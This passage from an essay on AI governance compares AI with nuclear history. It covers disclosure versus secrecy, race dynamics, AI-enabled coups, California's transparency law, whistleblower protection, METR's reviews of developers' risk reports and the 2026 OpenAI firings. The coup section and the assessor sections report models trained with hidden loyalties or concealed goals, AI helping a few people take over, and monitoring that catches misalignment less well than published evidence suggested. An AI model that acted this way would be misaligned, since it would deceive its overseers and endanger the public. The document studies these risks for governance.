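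A published test score shows rivals that an approach works, much as Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible. The score may also help rivals raise money. Someone with access to a model can also train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Kokotajlo's comparison with Soviet spying does not fully address how disclosure helps rivals, because other American companies may know much less about a secret project than the Chinese government does.

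A closer race could itself be dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues (2022) modelled technology races and found particular dangers when competitors are evenly matched.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 50 safety researchers and a six-month lead over its nearest rival. It can spend 50 × 6 = 300 researcher-months looking for faults before the rival catches up. Disclosure cuts the lead to four months but brings in 10,000 outsiders, who each contribute a twentieth as much as an insider because their access is limited. They add the equivalent of 500 insiders, so the search gets 550 × 4 = 2,200 researcher-months. The company would be better off searching alone only if disclosure cut its lead to less than about 16 days.

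However, the company also has to repair the faults it finds. If a repair takes five months, a company with a six-month lead can finish before its rivals catch up if it finds the fault in the first month, but a company with a four-month lead can't, even if it finds the fault on the first day. Disclosure is therefore most useful when faults are hard to find and quick to fix. When repairs are slow, the company needs its rivals to agree to wait.

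The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who has the best models | Who knows what they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in late 2026 | Company executives | Company staff | Staff, and some outside assessors |
| Central project with the seven features | The president and an expert board | Project staff | Project staff, the board and some officials |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A federal department, by approving deployment | Company staff | Staff and federal officials |
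| Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals | Company executives and some officials | Company staff, with monitored access for 10,000 researchers | The public |

Of the proposals here, only Kokotajlo's would give the public a great deal of information, but they would also do the least to change who makes decisions. Combining them with the bill would let a department that can refuse approval hear from thousands of independent researchers. They would be harder to adopt in a central project, because its sponsors want better security and would probably classify the test results.

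### A coup with few people

A president with sole authority to launch missiles can destroy a foreign city but cannot use missiles to govern a country. Governing takes soldiers, civil servants and other workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Company executives also depend on their staff. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within a week after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

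*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this limit by doing those people's jobs. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without settling what they should do if an order is illegal. An executive might secretly train a model to serve the executive's interests and to pass on that hidden loyalty to the models it helps build. Or a few people might keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into military computers or design weapons.

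Suppose a plot needs the silence of 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of warning someone. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If AI replaces 980 of them, the chance that none of the remaining 20 people warns anyone is 82%. The number of AI copies makes little difference, because copies of one model tend to make the same judgment. A thousand copies will probably all obey or all refuse, whereas a thousand soldiers might include a few who refuse.

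This also means training could protect a country better than soldiers do, if it made every copy of the model refuse to help with a coup. But the developers would have to define an illegal seizure of power well enough for the model to recognise one in a constitutional crisis, when officials may disagree about what the law requires. Many officers would also be reluctant to let a machine decide which orders to refuse.

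In 2025, Forethought believed that all this would take AI much more capable than existing systems, and that armies would be cautious about using it. Researchers had already trained models to hide a goal until they could act on it, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. Still, a coup might not need a whole army of robots, since in the past a few battalions have been enough when the rest of the army did not intervene.

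Forethought recommends having independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends against a single central project unless the country needs one to reduce other dangers. The risk of a coup is the most serious objection to centralisation, because merging developers removes careless competitors but also the organisations best able to notice a model with hidden loyalties. One answer is to give legislators, courts and independent auditors monitored use of the best models, so that they could keep the developers in check without terrorists getting the weights.

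### Laws and whistleblowers

In September 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, but these summaries are not automatically public. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. New York passed a similar law that December.

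Congress has done little, as Cappelletti notes. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a special committee on the danger of AI that automates AI research. Its members should come from states that don't profit from the industry, unlike several leading members of the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

The California law protects employees responsible for safety who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Federal law uses nearly the same words for government contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that this standard is hard to meet for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the dangers are. An engineer might reasonably fear that a model is deceiving its testers but be unable to show it. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe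 less likely.

A central project would also need a way to settle internal disagreements. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the critic's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. Critics could appeal, and a representative could speak for those who wanted to stay anonymous. But the official body that handles federal whistleblowers' cases says it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use such channels.

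### Outside assessors

Some companies have let outsiders review their risk assessments or examine their internal models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In early 2026, METR also examined the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

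METR has been willing to criticise its hosts. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR saw some unpublished material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also saw examples that Anthropic had left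 out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

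These assessors can find out more than most outside investigators of the nuclear programme could. But they can't stop a company from training or using a model, and they have access because the companies invited them. A legal right of access, like the one Congress gave the nuclear safety board, would at least make it harder for a company to shut them out after a bad review.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

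On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

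The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company with dangerous secrets needs rules about sharing them and the power to dismiss people who break those rules. It could also use the same rules to punish a critic, and the evidence that would show which happened may be confidential. Sagar described the same problem in government. An independent investigator with access to the messages could report whether the researchers broke the rules and whether the company enforced them equally against others. Whatever happened,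 employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less, so the agreements with assessors should state what employees may tell them.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear history is a reasonable guide to some of these questions. Hatz finds that researchers usually justify comparing AI to nuclear technology on the grounds that both came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to rival powers and could cause enormous harm. Toby Ord expects that important ideas would leak even from an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos. He therefore argues against delaying safety research until AI is nearly powerful enough to be dangerous, because rivals would then be too close behind to leave much time for it.

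The comparison is weaker where the technologies differ:

- Governments built the first bombs, but private companies lead in AI. The 1946 Act started with a programme that the state already owned, while a government that wanted to centralise AI would have to take over or direct several businesses.
- A bomb has few uses, but people use AI for medicine, programming and schoolwork. A rule as broad as Restricted Data would cover a large part of the economy.
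- Plutonium is scarce and hard to make, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. A thief who steals one bomb has one bomb.

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that rivals will reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Differences can also show which nuclear controls won't work for AI. Many researchers doubt that inspectors could monitor software the way they monitor uranium, so some propose controlling advanced chips instead. Developers need huge numbers of these chips, and few companies can make them. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and controlling them does much less once somebody has published or stolen the weights of a finished model.

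Model weights are easy to copy, which is a strong reason to guard them at least as closely as governments guard plutonium. It is a much weaker reason to hide test results, accident reports and safety cases. A rival may learn from these that something is possible, but nobody can run a model from them.
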